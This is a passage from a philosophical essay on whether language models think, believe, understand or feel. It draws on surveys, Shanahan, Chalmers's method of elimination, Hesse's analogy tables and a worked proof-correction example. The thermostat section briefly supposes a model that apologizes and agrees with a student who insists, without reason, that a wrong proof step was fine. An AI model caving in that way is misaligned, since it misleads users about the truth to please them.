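| January 2025, users only | The model I use most shows a capacity to think and reason, at least some of the time | 39% |
| January 2025, users only | It acts as if it understands me, at least some of the time | 40% |
| January 2025, users only | It seems to express sadness | 11% |
| January 2025, users only | Language models are smarter than I am | 49% |
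| Late 2024, all adults | Sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% (45% said no, 38% were not sure) |
| July 2026, all adult citizens | AI is better than people at questions that need complex reasoning | 33% (28% said it is worse) |

(The statements are paraphrases.) None of them is quite Turing's question. Someone can say that a salesman acts as if he understands her without believing that he does, so the 40 per cent may include people who think the model understands nothing. The YouGov question is about results, and a person can admit that a calculator is better than she is at long division without thinking it has a mind.

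The Elon figures also suggest that people don't connect being smart with thinking in the way philosophers expect. Of the users, 49 per cent called the models smarter than themselves but only 39 per cent saw a capacity to think and reason, so at least a tenth called the models smarter without seeing that capacity. Perhaps they use "smart" for anything that gets answers right, as people do with phones.

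Belief in sentient AI doesn't seem to be growing quickly. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, found that one in five American adults believed in 2023 that sentient AI exists, slightly more than in late 2024. The Sentience Institute also put its 2024 questions to 1,510 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers. Only 11 per cent of them said that sentient AI exists, although 64 per cent had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29 per cent of the main sample. The Prolific volunteers were also more liberal and less religious, and Pauketat and colleagues found that exposure to AI went with more moral concern for it, so the lower figure doesn't show that talking to a machine makes people stop believing it has feelings.

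### What journalists write when nobody asks

People also choose verbs for machines without thinking about minds. A study by Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith, published in November 2025 and covered by SciTechDaily, examined the mental verbs that writers use with "AI" and "ChatGPT". The team searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for verbs such as "thinks", "knows" and "understands", according to Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It's Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous*. News From The States reports that the researchers were surprised to find news writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. Even when writers used "learns", the context showed that they were not always treating the technology as a person.

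That last finding shows that counting verbs alone can mislead. A reporter who writes that a program "learns from millions of photographs" may mean only that engineers trained it on them. News writing also goes through editors, so it is a poor guide to what people say at home.

Other research seems to suggest the opposite. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, cites studies that found that anthropomorphic language (language that treats a thing as human) has increased in computer science papers, and that the public sees AI as more human-like than it used to. The two bodies of research could both be right, since anthropomorphic language can be uncommon and still be spreading.

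Turing predicted that both the use of words and general opinion would change, and Rapaport seems right that only the first has changed so far. People can say in conversation that a chatbot "thinks" something without anyone correcting them. But anyone who told those 500 users in January 2025 that the models really do think should have expected an argument, because most of them wouldn't say that a model shows a capacity to think even some of the time.

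If opinion does seem to follow, people may only be using the word "thinks" more loosely. A pollster could test this by asking those who say that a chatbot thinks whether it might still be thinking about their question the next morning, with the conversation closed. If they find that absurd, they probably mean "thinks" in a looser sense. None of these surveys asked anything like this.

### What "it" refers to

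*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) complains that people ask whether "the AI" thinks or suffers before settling what the phrase refers to. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London made a similar complaint in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). People use "language model" for two things. One is what he calls the bare-bones model, a mathematical function that takes a piece of text and gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The other is the chatbot, a larger program that calls this function repeatedly to compose a reply and then waits for the user to respond.

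Shanahan imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a chatbot, and gets the same answer. Alice might remark that both of them knew. Shanahan has no quarrel with the remark as a convenient way of talking, since people also say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, and nobody asks the watch to try harder. But he denies that the chatbot knows it in the sense that Bob does:

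1. The bare model only estimates which words are likely to follow which.
2. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Otherwise, something that expects "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.
3. The whole chatbot is at least the right sort of thing to have beliefs. But nothing has beliefs about the world unless it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world.
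4. A simple chatbot can't look at anything, and it can't consult anyone either.
5. So it doesn't have beliefs in the full sense.

The nursery rhyme shows that predicting a word isn't always knowing a fact, but sometimes it could be, because a model might predict "Burundi" using something inside it that works like a map. Shanahan considers this possibility and replies that no mechanism inside the bare model could be sensitive to truth, since the model has nothing to check its words against. He compares it to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge but doesn't know anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a similar comparison with snow: a walker can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the snow knows nothing about wildlife. This is a good reason not to infer that a model knows things merely because we can learn from it. It leaves open whether the model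 has internal states that deserve to be called beliefs, which the paper treats as a separate question.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that when he writes that models "do not literally have beliefs", he means that "belief" is not always an appropriate word for what lies behind a model's statement, even where it would be appropriate if a person had said the same thing. Some readers had taken him to be saying that a chatbot is *just* a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. He rejects that reading and regrets some of the sentences that invited it. He takes his approach from Wittgenstein and says he is making no metaphysical claim.

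He is also more explicit about what a chatbot lacks. We can't ask it whether that pot over there is full of water, because it can't go and look, and he thinks the word "belief" originally applies where one can go and find out. But he ranks systems by how many caveats "believes" needs when we apply it to them. A bare model needs the most, followed by a simple chatbot, and then by systems that can take in pictures, fetch web pages or run programs. Systems that control a robot's body need the fewest.

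Many systems can now check some of what they say. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic model as a language model plus a "harness", the code that lets it use tools and feeds the results back to it. Suppose such a system says that a program works, runs it, gets an error message and withdraws the claim. This is a modest version of going to look at the pot. The model inside still predicts tokens, as it did in 2022. But the argument about Alice's chatbot concerned a system that couldn't check anything, so anyone who applies it to a system that can will have to replace the fourth step.

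### Going the whole hog

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever's "Whole Hog Thesis", that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, which can know, believe, desire and wonder about things. They think people make sense of chatbots by ascribing many attitudes and abilities to them together.

This is nearly the opposite of McCarthy's advice to consider mental words one at a time, and it is somewhat persuasive. If a woman says that a chatbot answered her question, it would be odd for her to add that it had no idea what she was asking. And if it did have an idea, presumably it believed that its answer was relevant. But the claim that these states come together doesn't tell us whether a chatbot has them. Someone who is certain that ChatGPT doesn't want anything can use the same claim to conclude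 that it doesn't believe anything either, and that we are speaking loosely when we say it "answered".

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* argues that a chatbot's sentences mean something, but that the system producing them doesn't need mental states for this to be so. A "Wet paint" sign would be a simple example, since its words mean something and the sign has no beliefs, although the person who wrote it believed the paint was wet.

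*AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives a more cautious argument for ascribing beliefs and desires to language agents. It goes through several philosophical accounts of belief and desire, and concludes that many of them allow such systems to have both. A system that stores sentences about its situation and acts on them seems to have beliefs if a belief is whatever plays the role that common sense gives to beliefs. It may not have them if a belief has to play the role described by a scientific theory of *human* cognition, because the system is built so differently from a human. The disagreement is then about which account of belief is correct, and studying chatbots won't settle that.

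### An argument that they don't think

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang offered a short argument in 2024, which Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out and try to answer:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So they don't think.

Being rational, on this definition, means making correct inferences in most cases, that is, drawing conclusions that one's premises support. The first step rests on the idea that if something *never* drew a conclusion its evidence supported, it would be better to say that it doesn't think at all than that it thinks extremely badly. The second step rests on a view like Shanahan's about Burundi. If a model had beliefs to reason from, they would be about patterns of words, and beliefs about words don't support conclusions about countries.

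Gottlieb and his co-authors deny the first step. They argue that anyone who is irrational makes bad inferences, that a bad inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is thinking. A teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. But the teacher can recognize a bad inference because the same pupil makes plenty of good ones. If every line on the page were unconnected with the line before, she might well wonder whether the pupil had been reasoning at all, and Stoljar and Zhang's case is more like that one.

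The more interesting part of the reply is a third possibility, that models think without reasoning. A person who was sick after eating lutefisk may feel ill whenever she smells it, even after learning that someone had poisoned that particular plate. Evidence doesn't touch this link between the smell and the nausea. Psychologists can weaken such a link by presenting one thing repeatedly without the other, which they call extinction, or by attaching an opposite reward or punishment, which they call counterconditioning. Gottlieb and colleagues propose that if these are the only direct ways to change how someone gets from one thought to another, and giving her reasons isn't, then the step is probably associative. They then look at the ways to change what a model does:

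- *More training on text.* A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will continue "sleep" with "furiously". Train it on the whole of Wikipedia, where the two words rarely meet, and it stops. They count this as extinction.
- *Training on human ratings.* If raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops writing it. They count this as counterconditioning.
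- *Turning up the temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely. This affects every step alike, so they don't count it as changing any particular one.
- *Talking to it.* They admit that this is the tricky case, but hold that it isn't a way of giving the model reasons either.

They conclude that if models think, they probably think only by association. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the last item. A child who learns long division from ticks and crosses has also had something like reward and punishment, but nobody infers that she divides by association, because we can also tell her that she forgot to carry the 1. A user can tell a chatbot the same thing, and it will often redo the sum from that point. Perhaps this is only one string of words setting off another, but someone would have to show that, and it is roughly what the two sides disagreed about at the start.

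### A chatbot that passes every test

The word "understands" is also difficult, because people who agree about everything a system does can still disagree about what counts as understanding. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) suggest how to make such claims precise without defending a definition. They recommend saying which system is supposed to understand which subject, and whether good performance is itself understanding or only evidence of it.

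Their example is a pair of programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, and EQUATION uses Newton's formula, distance = ½ × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. The formula ignores air resistance, so EQUATION gets 76 per cent of the test questions right, while LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent. An imaginary Dr Benchmark says that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scores higher. Dr Decode says that EQUATION does because it contains the relation between time and distance. If the table has entries only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP has no answer for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres. Dr Benchmark could reasonably reply that the test should have included such questions, but this brings him closer to Dr Decode, who can explain *why* LOOK-UP fails them.

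In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) argue that the disagreement over whether language models understand is really about consciousness. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but experiences nothing. Their version is a chatbot called Z, whose code and training data are open to everyone. Z does at least as well as people on every language test that anyone will ever devise, apparently without experiencing anything. Goldstein and Stanovsky ask whether Z understands. A reader who says yes is using a functional definition, under which understanding a task means performing it at least as well as a human expert. A reader who says no, they argue, must also be requiring consciousness, because nothing else distinguishes Z from us.

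A reader might also say no because Z could be a gigantic version of LOOK-UP. The paper argues that people can produce infinitely many sentences and a finite machine can store only finitely many, so a table would fail somewhere. This proves a little less than the paper claims, because a human tester can ask only finitely many questions in a lifetime. A better argument is that a table with an answer to every conversation people might have would be far too large to build.

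Z shows that some people who argue over understanding define it differently. Jefferson, whom Turing quoted, required feeling. But consciousness doesn't explain the whole debate, because some of the people in it could agree that Z is unconscious and still disagree. Shanahan withholds "believes" from a simple chatbot because it can't check anything, and he treats consciousness as a separate and much harder topic. Gottlieb and his co-authors assume that thinking can be entirely unconscious but still doubt that models reason. Even the passage that Goldstein and Stanovsky quote from critics of language models is about common ground and the intention to communicate, and doesn't mention experience.

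### An error in a proof

Suppose a student has to decide whether a whole number n must be divisible by 12 if its square is. She writes, "12 divides n × n, so 12 divides n", and shows this to a language model. The model correctly replies that the step is wrong, because 12 divides 6 × 6, which is 36, but doesn't divide 6. It adds, also correctly, that her assumption proves the weaker claim that n is divisible by 6. A system with a harness could also run a short program to look for more counterexamples.

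People who compare the model to a **cup** are right that a correct reply can come from something that understands nothing. If this exercise and its correction were in the training text, the model may have done little more than LOOK-UP does. The student can find out more by asking the model whether her step would have worked with 10 in place of 12. It would, because a number whose square is divisible by 10 must be divisible by 2 and by 5, and so by 10. A model that had only picked up the rule "this works for primes" would say no, because 10 isn't prime. The step actually fails for numbers with a repeated prime factor, such as 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3. The more such changes the model handles correctly, the worse the cup comparison fits, because a cup holds only what somebody poured into it.

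The **submarine** comparison suggests that the dispute is only about a word, since people who refuse to say that submarines swim still expect them to travel underwater. Suppose two teachers read the exchange, and one says that the model understood the proof while the other says that it merely checked it. If they expect the same of it on every later proof, and agree about how it found the error, they may well differ only over a word. More likely, the second teacher expects the model to fail when the mistake is subtler. Then they disagree about the model itself, and testing it on another proof will show who was right.

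If we compared a language model to an **airplane**, we would look for one explanation that covers both the mathematician and the machine. Shanahan finds it harder to say whether models reason than whether they believe, because logic doesn't depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without examining Gilfred. Shanahan says we can trust a theorem-proving program because the process that produces each line has the same structure as the logic. To trust a language model's arguments fully in the same way, we would have to look inside it and find a similar mechanism.

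If researchers found a mechanism common to human reasoning and the model's, they would have a reason to say the model "reasons", much as lift gives us a reason to say a plane "flies". But requiring a known mechanism may be too strict. Mathematicians often notice that a step looks wrong before they can say why, and we accept that they reason even though nobody has traced the mechanism. We don't yet have a looser theory that explains their hunches. Such a theory might also cover the model's, or the two might turn out to have little in common.

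The comparison with a simulated storm fits the model's result badly. A simulated storm leaves the street dry, but the model did find the mistake in the student's proof. Its counterexample is as good as one from her professor, and she can check it in her head, so it belongs with the sums and proofs that a simulation really produces. Searle would still deny that the model understands the proof, but he would need his Chinese room argument to support that.

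Wittgenstein's pot gives no grounds for saying that it understands anything, but the model gives several of the grounds a teacher relies on. It explains the mistake, produces an example and saves what it can of the argument. Shanahan's objection about the other pot, the one with water in it, is also weakest here, since everything that matters is on the page. But we also expect a pupil who has understood to know better next week. As Lin points out, the model itself doesn't go on learning while people use it, though a product built around it may store their conversations. If the model makes the student's mistake itself the next day, her teacher won't know quite what to say. The model can't have forgotten the correction, as a pupil would have, because it never retained it.

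When we compare the model to a **thermostat**, we ascribe a belief to it and see what that belief predicts. If the model believes that the step fails for 12 because of the repeated factor, it should reject the same step for 18 and accept it for 30. We could predict a real thermostat's behavior just as well by talking about a switch, but nobody has an equally short description of the model in terms of tokens and probabilities, so the word "believes" is more useful for the model. It could also be the wrong word. If the student insists without giving any reason that her step was fine, and the model apologizes and agrees, then the belief we ascribed led to a wrong prediction.

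### "I am in pain"

If the model is asked how it is and writes "I am in pain", the cup and storm comparisons fit better than they did for the proof. The cup is a fair warning, since the model could have picked up the sentence from human writing. The storm fits better because pain, unlike a proof, doesn't consist of symbols. Even on Chalmers's view, the sentence alone doesn't show that the model is in pain, because it doesn't show how the model is organized inside.

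The model also resembles the pot in the fairy tale, which behaves like a person mainly by talking. If a model says it is in pain, we can apply the method used for the thermostat and ask what else we should expect if that is true. The model might give up a task that it says hurts, or go out of its way to avoid it. But a model playing a suffering character would do the same, and Shanahan suggests that we can describe models in human terms with less risk if we think of them as playing roles. A user could test whether the pain is part of a role by asking the model to play a cheerful character instead. If it then stops reporting pain, the pain was probably part of the role, although people in pain can also act cheerful when asked.

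The airplane comparison is the least useful, because it would require an explanation of pain that covers both people and programs, and we have even less of one than we have for reasoning. The submarine comparison doesn't help either, for the same reason it didn't help the cook with her lobster.

When a chatbot's reply says "I am in pain", it is also unclear what "I" refers to. If something is in pain, we need to know what it is to help it. The same model may be generating replies to thousands of people at that moment, and most of those replies may say that it is fine. This problem didn't arise with the proof, because the student could use the correction whether the model, the chatbot or the chatbot together with its tools had found the error.

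## What decides whether a comparison works

A comparison can be good for one purpose and bad for another. A language model is not much like a cup when it corrects a proof, but it is more like one when it writes "I am in pain". The table lists the six comparisons and the conclusions people usually draw from them.

| Comparison | What it shares with the real case | What is missing | What English speakers say | Usual conclusion about machines |
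|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | water gets inside | swallowing, or any act of its own | it doesn't drink | a right answer doesn't require understanding |
| Submarine | it crosses the sea | moving limbs or a moving body | it sails; they hesitate over "swims" | whether machines think is irrelevant, or only about words |
| Airplane | it stays up and crosses the sky | flapping | it flies | a machine can think by its own method |
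| Simulated storm | the pattern of wind and rain | air and water | it leaves nobody wet | simulated understanding isn't understanding |
| Iron pot | nothing, unless it talks, as in a fairy tale | behavior like a living person's | it can't be in pain | mental words apply only to what behaves like us |
| Thermostat | the heating comes on when the room is cold | other beliefs, and any concept of heat | it "thinks" the room is cold, half in jest | simple machines have a few beliefs, or a theory that says so is wrong |

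In every comparison except the pot, the object does part of what a person, an animal or a storm does, but another part is missing. People often use the verb to decide whether the missing part matters.

### Changing the verb and nothing else

Suppose a language model finds the mistake in a student's proof by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. A critic says that a submarine crosses the sea without swimming, so the model can find the mistake without thinking. His friend replies that an airplane crosses the sky with an engine and still flies, so the model finds the mistake with a processor and still thinks. The critic answers that a cup fills with water without drinking, so the model can find the mistake without thinking after all. They have reversed the conclusion twice by changing the verb, and have learned nothing about the model.

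Both sides could argue from the same object by choosing a different verb. Submarines dive, as whales and swimmers do, so the friend could have used the submarine to argue that machines think. Airplanes land, as geese do, but they never perch, so the critic could have used the airplane to argue the opposite. The adjective "artificial" is no more reliable. *Philosophical Foundations* points out that artificial sweeteners are sweeteners but artificial flowers are not flowers, and nobody can tell from the phrase "artificial intelligence" whether it names a kind of intelligence.

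The simulated storm comparison is harder to reverse, because calling simulated rain "wet" doesn't make anyone wet. We would have to change the simulation. The same chapter notes that a Hollywood storm, with sprinklers and wind machines, does soak the actors. The difference is that sprinklers spray water and computers don't. When we replace "swim" with "fly", by contrast, the difference may be only a fact about English, unless one explanation covers both the old and new cases, as it does for birds and airplanes.

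### What each verb requires

The verbs differ partly in whether they describe a manner, as "swim" does, or only a result. Levin and Rappaport Hovav (2008), in *Lexicalized Manner and Result Are in Complementary Distribution*, count "clean" and "fill" among the result verbs. A woman can scrub a pan and leave it dirty, but she can't clean it and leave it dirty. Result verbs extend easily to machines. People say a dishwasher cleans plates, but saying it scrubs them would be odd, because it only sprays them with hot water.

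This doesn't fully explain the submarine and the airplane, because linguists usually count both "swim" and "fly" as manner verbs. According to the textbook chapter, "fly", unlike "swim", doesn't restrict the means of moving.

"Think" is not a result verb, since someone can think about a puzzle all night without solving it. "Solve" is one, which may be why people who readily say that a program solved a puzzle hesitate to say that it thought about the puzzle. But we can't tell from their hesitation whether "think" applies only to an activity done in certain ways, like "swim", or to one done in very different ways, like "fly".

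Some verbs also require an agent, something that performs the act. A cup left out in the rain fills but doesn't drink, because it isn't performing an act. The agent doesn't have to decide anything; a newborn drinks from a bottle without deciding to. "Murder" requires an intention as well, so a falling roof tile can kill a man but can't murder him. It is circular to argue that robots have no minds because they can kill but never murder, since the only reason to withhold "murder" from them is that we already believe they intend nothing. By contrast, we can withhold "swim" from a submarine without any opinion about whether it has a mind.

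### Likenesses, differences and the links between them

In 1934 a pharmacologist named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds similar in chemical structure to morphine. One made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain. Tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it did, and doctors still call the drug meperidine.

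The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* includes this case in its account of how analogies can support a conclusion. Much of that account concerns the British philosopher Mary Hesse, who in 1966 proposed writing an analogy as a table with two columns. One column lists the features of the familiar thing, here morphine, and the other lists the corresponding features of the new thing. With terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes, we can sort the rows into three groups:

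- The *positive analogy* consists of known likenesses, such as the chemical structure and the curved tails.
- The *negative analogy* consists of known differences.
- The *neutral analogy* consists of features that the familiar thing has and the new thing may or may not have. Before the tests, pain relief was one of these.

Hesse's main contribution concerns the links *within* a column. If morphine's structure causes both the curved tails and the pain relief, a drug with a similar structure may well do both. She therefore requires that the known likenesses be causally connected with the feature we hope to infer, and that no known difference affect anything essential to that connection. Physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by comparing heat with a flowing fluid. The analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved,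 because conservation was central to the theory of flow.

Counting likenesses is not enough to judge a comparison. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same color as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

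Hesse's requirements are too strict in some fields. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, and a mathematician might guess from this that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. She would be right, although the link between being square and having the largest area is a proof rather than a cause. Paul Bartha, whose 2010 theory the encyclopedia also describes, requires a clear connection in the familiar case, which can be a cause, a proof or something else. He then asks whether anything we know prevents the same connection in the new case.

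### The submarine in two columns

Here is the submarine comparison in Hesse's form, as used to argue that the dispute over thinking machines is only about a word.

| | Submarine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | It gets where a swimmer might get | It gives answers that a person might give |
| Known likeness | It has a propeller, not limbs | It has electronic circuits, not neurons |
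| Known likeness | Speakers hesitate over "swims" | Speakers hesitate over "thinks" |
| Known difference | Engineers can fully explain how it moves | Nobody can fully explain how it reaches its answers |
| Known difference | Nobody trained it on records of swimmers | Developers trained it on human writing |
| Undecided | Once we know how it moves, only the word "swim" is left to settle | Once we know how it works, is only the word "think" left to settle? |

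The submarine entry in the last row is true because "swim" concerns only how a body moves in water, and engineers know how a submarine moves. None of the three likenesses explains why the entry is true. Speakers' hesitation, for example, doesn't make a dispute verbal. A family may hesitate to say that a patient who can't move or speak understands her visitors because they don't know whether she can follow what they tell her, not because they are unsure about the word.

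To carry the conclusion over to the language model, we would have to know that "think" also concerns only what an engineer could discover. The people in the dispute disagree about exactly that, so the comparison gives them no reason to change their minds. (The fact that nobody can fully explain the model is less of an obstacle, because researchers may explain it one day.)

The same comparison gives much better support to Dijkstra's own conclusion in *The threats to computing science*, that Turing's question is irrelevant to computing science. Nothing in the table suggests that a programmer writing payroll software needs the word "think" any more than a naval engineer needs "swim". She would need it if her employer asked her to build a companion that really cares about a lonely man, or told her not to build anything that could suffer.

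The comparison is even weaker as an argument that a computer doesn't understand, which is how Thakkar uses it. We don't say that a submarine swims, because the English word "swim" requires a moving body. Thakkar's conclusion depends on "understand" having a similar requirement, which the submarine example can't establish. The encyclopedia criticizes Hesse on related grounds, for treating some differences as essential without first asking what the analogy is for.

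Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* distinguishes predictive from conceptual analogical reasoning. Schaumann's analogy was predictive, and experiments could have shown him wrong. The submarine comparison doesn't help predict what a language model will do next, so it seems better suited to a conceptual use, such as proposing how to talk about machines.

### Banning the disputed word

The American philosopher William James described a man walking round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what they mean by "going round", and that the dispute ends once they make this clear. The man goes round the squirrel in the sense that he passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but not in the sense that he gets from its front to its side and then behind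 it.

Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), looks for a way to recognize such verbal disputes even if nobody can define the disputed word. He recommends a test that he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence without those words that the parties still disagree about. This disagreement has to be part of the original one, and it must not be verbal itself.
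3. If they find such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal. If they can't find one, it probably was.

The new sentence doesn't have to mean the same as the old one. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael knows that the whale has lungs and warm blood, but he still calls it a fish, contradicting the biologist Linnaeus. Chalmers suggests that the two may agree about everything except whether the word "fish" covers animals that look and live like fish. We can see this without defining "fish" exactly.

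Suppose Ruth says that submarines swim, Tom says that they don't, and they agree to stop using the word. Ruth says that a submarine pushes itself through the water. Tom agrees, but points out that it uses a propeller and has no arms or tail. Ruth accepts this and adds that it can steer and change depth, which Tom accepts too. She then asks whether he expects a submarine to do anything she doesn't expect. He says no, he just wouldn't have described it her way, so they have nothing left to dispute.

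They go on to the language model that corrected the proof. Ruth says it thinks and Tom says it doesn't, and they ban the words "think", "understand" and "reason". "It found the mistake," says Ruth, "and I'd expect it to find a similar one tomorrow." Tom expects that too, and he doesn't dispute her account of how the program works. "But when I look for a mistake, I'm puzzled," he says, "and then I suddenly see it and feel relieved. I don't believe the machine feels anything." Ruth believes it does feel something, though perhaps nothing much like Tom's relief.

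Ruth and Tom still disagree about whether the model feels anything after they ban the word "thinks". That disagreement is also part of their original dispute if Ruth would stop saying that the model thinks once convinced that it feels nothing, and Tom would start saying so once convinced that it does feel. But two engineers who are both sure that the model feels nothing could still argue over "thinks", and find after banning the word that they agree about everything else. Chalmers stresses that whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people having it, and not only on the sentence they dispute, so nobody can show once and for all that "Can machines think?" is a verbal question.

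### Words with no replacement

Tom and Ruth could continue the test by banning "feel", "experience" and "conscious". They would soon have no way to state their disagreement, but that wouldn't show it was only verbal, because they may just have run out of words. Chalmers imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". If its speakers banned that word, they couldn't state any disagreement about height, but they might still have one.

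He thinks some English words are in a similar position. Two people could agree on everything else about a mouse, including its brain and behavior, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. He calls this a *bedrock* dispute, meaning a real disagreement that nobody can restate in more basic words. Disagreements about what people morally ought to do may be another example.

A claim that a word is bedrock needs support, because anyone losing an argument could make it. If two people agree on everything about a vehicle except whether to call it a car, they probably disagree only about the word. "Swim" seems to be like "car". "Conscious" is harder to classify, and Chalmers admits that he has no foolproof method for deciding which words are bedrock. He mentions Dennett's view that once we know what a creature can detect and report, and whether it can think about its own thoughts, any further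 question about its consciousness is empty. Ruth and Tom's remaining disagreement is probably verbal if Dennett is right, but probably not if Chalmers is.

The method of elimination can't decide between Dennett and Chalmers, but it shows Ruth and Tom that they have been arguing about feeling, not proofs. If Tom still wants to call their dispute merely verbal, he should be able to offer one meaning of "feel" that makes Ruth right and another that makes him right. He could do this for "swim" in a sentence. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who dismisses a philosophical debate as merely verbal, partly because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully.

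A word can be hard to replace even if it isn't bedrock. When a teacher says that a pupil understands fractions, she implies that he will cope with problems she hasn't thought of yet. If we ban "understands", she can list the problems she expects him to solve, but she can't finish the list. This loss barely weakens the test, because Chalmers asks only for a sentence that captures part of the dispute, such as a prediction about one new problem.

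### When it matters which word we choose

Even if a dispute about a machine were wholly verbal, how people settled it might still matter. Chalmers observes that what counts as "marriage" or "murder" may in some sense be a question about words, but the answer can change people's lives. He also gives a lighter example, a Monty Python sketch in which a customer who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. Chalmers uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about what a word *ought* to mean.

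Words such as "understands" and "decides" affect how people treat a machine. If a hospital tells its nurses that a program understands drug interactions, they may stop checking its advice about unusual patients, since a pharmacist who understands drug interactions can usually handle such patients. If a bank says that its program decided to refuse a loan, the applicant may blame the program instead of the people who chose to use it. Someone who believes that a machine is in pain has a reason to stop what he is doing to it. By contrast, sailors would not treat a submarine differently if their navy said that it swims.

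Astronomers made one such decision in public when they reclassified Pluto. In 2005 they announced the discovery of Eris, a more distant body about the same size, and expected to find more like it. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to deny that Eris was one too. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto shares its region with many other icy bodies, so it became a dwarf planet.

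The astronomers' vote changed nothing about Pluto itself, and Chalmers calls the dispute over whether it is a planet "manifestly verbal". But the astronomers had reasons for their choice. A definition that groups bodies with similar histories may be more useful than one that keeps the familiar list of nine, though someone who cares more about tradition may prefer the list. Chalmers thinks the dispute is best understood as one about how people should use the word "planet", given its roles in science and culture.

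The article in The Conversation about Siri and Cortana applies this to machines. It argues that defining a concept is a pragmatic choice, and that we would decide that machines understand rather than discover it, just as we decided that Pluto isn't a planet. But the article also says that nobody could be justified in resenting Amazon's assistant Alexa or feeling grateful to it, because Alexa isn't the sort of thing that could care or be cared about. This claim about Alexa, like a claim that lobsters feel pain, is not a choice of definition.

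The article's example of care robots shows the difference. It cites the cognitive scientist Maggie Boden's warning that it is emotionally dangerous to give old people robots that can't care for them but to which they could become deeply attached. A manufacturer could answer that its robot does care, by defining "care" as bringing medicine on time and asking about the grandchildren. But a widow who wanted to know whether the robot would miss her would learn nothing from that definition, and might reasonably feel cheated.

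So a decision about a mental word can go wrong in a way that the vote on Pluto could not. Astronomers who regret their definition can vote again, and Pluto will not have been harmed. If people decide that "pain" doesn't apply to machines, and some machines do feel pain, they will have chosen badly even if the definition was clear and convenient. They can also go wrong in the other direction, by giving machines that feel nothing the money and sympathy that other people need.
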